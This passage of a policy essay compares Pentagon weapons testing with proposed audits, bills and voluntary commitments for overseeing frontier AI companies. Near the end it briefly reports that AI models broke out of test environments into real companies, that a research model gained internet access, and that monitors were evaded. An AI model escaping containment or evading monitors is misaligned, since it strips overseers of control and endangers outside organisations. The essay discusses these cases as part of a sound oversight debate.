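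At the federal level, companies have mostly made promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that the administration calls "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the signatories, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The pledge sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had told the Senate in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A company that hires an auditor can usually end the contract, as the Pentagon did with its test contractors in 2025.

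Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals in Congress that would go further. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Check | Who tests | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors whom the company hires | The company decides |
| CAISI today | Government staff, by voluntary agreement | None in law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
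| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | An advanced model would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model |
| Pentagon test director, for comparison | Military users, under plans the director approves | Full production waits for the director's report, but the Pentagon may overrule it |

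All three proposals would give the government more power over AI models than the test director has over weapons, but it would need enough staff to use that power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about an earlier proposal, under which CAISI would have had to test models before release but could not have blocked them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could have released the model anyway, so the check would have depended on CAISI's capacity to finish the tests in time. After its cuts, the Pentagon's test office was following about a third fewer programmes, though its legal duties had not changed. A legislator who wants a check to last should probably write its staffing into the law as well.

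Companies also try to shape the rules that would bind them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. This is one critic's reading of a leaked draft. Still, the Pentagon opposed creating the test director in 1983, so it would not be surprising if AI companies also preferred a weaker examiner.

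### Checks that depend on goodwill

Hegseth's order to shrink the test office targeted functions that the law did not require. This suggests that leaders who want speed will cut voluntary checks on AI first.

The federal government's record fits this pattern, since federal checks on AI disappeared and came back in another form within two years, with no new act of Congress. The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling the Biden administration's AI safety work, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and by May 2026 it was negotiating with the companies over a new effort of its own. An executive order in June gave the testing of cyber capabilities to the Treasury and the security agencies. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order did not mention CAISI, which had been testing models for years. The order also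 ruled out reading its voluntary framework as authority for mandatory licensing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Yet by December Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company says its commitment has not changed and that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that would call for a pause. If the safeguards work that well, Anthropic would have given up little by keeping the pledge.

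The best evidence against the prediction is the set of safety measures OpenAI took in 2026, most of which no law required. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. It has also begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe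 enough, though it calls fully rigorous ones an aspiration.

The military has also tightened checks after accidents, as when the Air Force restricted Patriot crews in 2003. Checks are harder to maintain once memories of the accident fade but the burden remains. The Navy let the *Gettysburg* sail with little joint training 36 years after the *Vincennes* disaster.

OpenAI's pauses were also narrow. On 28 August, ten days after saying its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, the company began training a model that it called significantly more powerful than Astra, its strongest public model. Both statements can be true because training has several stages. A fairer test of OpenAI's goodwill will come when the 20% overhead of monitoring or an unfavourable safety case is holding up a launch and a rival has already released a comparable model.

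### Rivals who each expect to be safer

General Fogleman wanted the Predator for the Air Force partly because he thought the Army would mishandle it. AI companies reason similarly. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and said neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. Bengio reports the same belief at each of the American companies.

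Schneider found that a service may seek control of a technology it dislikes to keep a rival from owning it. Her account may predict more about AI companies than any theory of professions, since it explains how people who fear a technology can still hurry to build it. But a defence secretary could give the Predator to one service and tell the other to stop, and nobody has that power over the AI companies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks luck partly explains why Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

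### Whether to stay inside

In October Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough. He has a stake in where they go, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that it needs more people.

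The military cases suggest his advice is right only under certain conditions. John Hawley warned the Army about the Patriot's automatic mode in 1992 and was still finding the same kinds of errors 25 years later. Much of what outsiders know about the Patriot's faults comes from him, but his warnings alone changed little. Matt Jaffe's managers at the company that built Aegis overruled him. Jack Krings, the first test director, had also worked in industry, but his experience probably counted for more once he had a post outside industry with a legal right to see the services' test records.

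Benton has moved from Anthropic to METR, which is independent of the companies but relies on them for access. The SAFE AI Act proposes posts with a legal right of access, but they don't exist yet. If the most worried staff leave before those posts are created, companies will lose their internal critics while outsiders still can't see in. Coxon's departure suggests that people who leave and people who stay can also support each other. His statement drew wide attention partly because Marks and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed with much of it while keeping their jobs.

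### Where the comparison fails

A pilot's government salary doesn't depend on how many drones the Air Force buys, but employees of AI companies often own shares in their employer. In September, Anthropic was reportedly preparing a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, with OpenAI aiming for more than $1 trillion. A 0.001% stake in a $1 trillion company would be worth $10 million. An AI employee who calls for a slowdown is therefore usually arguing against their own wealth, which makes the warning more credible than the pilots' warnings about drones, which protected their careers. The shares also give everyone else at the company a reason to stay quiet.

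AI safety has no shared licence either. Rated pilots and judge advocates hold credentials that their employer did not invent, and a service that wants to replace them has to find others with the same credentials, whereas an AI company can call anyone a safety researcher. After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees" there. Hawley and Mares estimate that becoming even an entry-level expert takes about two years of full-time practice, so few people in such a young company can have had time for much more. Abbott's theory is about groups that control a defined area of work, and the people who check AI models don't yet control one.

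Realistic trials are harder to run for AI models than for drones. A drone that fails on a test range usually comes down within the range, but in 2026 models from several developers broke out of their test environments and into real companies. Testers can reduce this risk by cutting off internet access, as OpenAI has done in training, but then they learn less about how a model behaves with a connection. OpenAI has said that tests work better when they match the settings and long running times of actual use, and it found that one of its models remembered instructions less reliably in long sessions. The Patriot's failure at Dhahran also came from a gap between expected and actual running times.

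Frontier AI also changes much faster than weapons do. Hawley could study the same weapon for decades. OpenAI's main safety framework dates mostly from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still hypothetical, and by August 2026 the company was rewriting it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from under 1% to 26% in six months. Military experience with slow, legally protected testing may therefore carry over poorly, even if its lessons about independence are sound.

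The AI experts' warning also differs from the pilots'. Pilots argued that only pilots could do the job safely, which is the kind of claim Abbott's theory expects a profession to make. Hubinger says that nobody, including his own team, can yet do the job safely. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Professions rarely say they can't do their own work, so self-interest is a poor explanation of the warning, though fear can bring a research field money and attention.

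Accident records could in principle settle the argument about pilots, because there were enough drone crashes to count. Hubinger's estimate can't be tested this way. If the true chance were 10%, the decade would still pass safely nine times in ten, so a safe decade would be little evidence of whether he had been right. The nearest substitute for an accident rate is a count of smaller failures, such as break-ins and evaded monitors, and so far the companies themselves hold most of those records.
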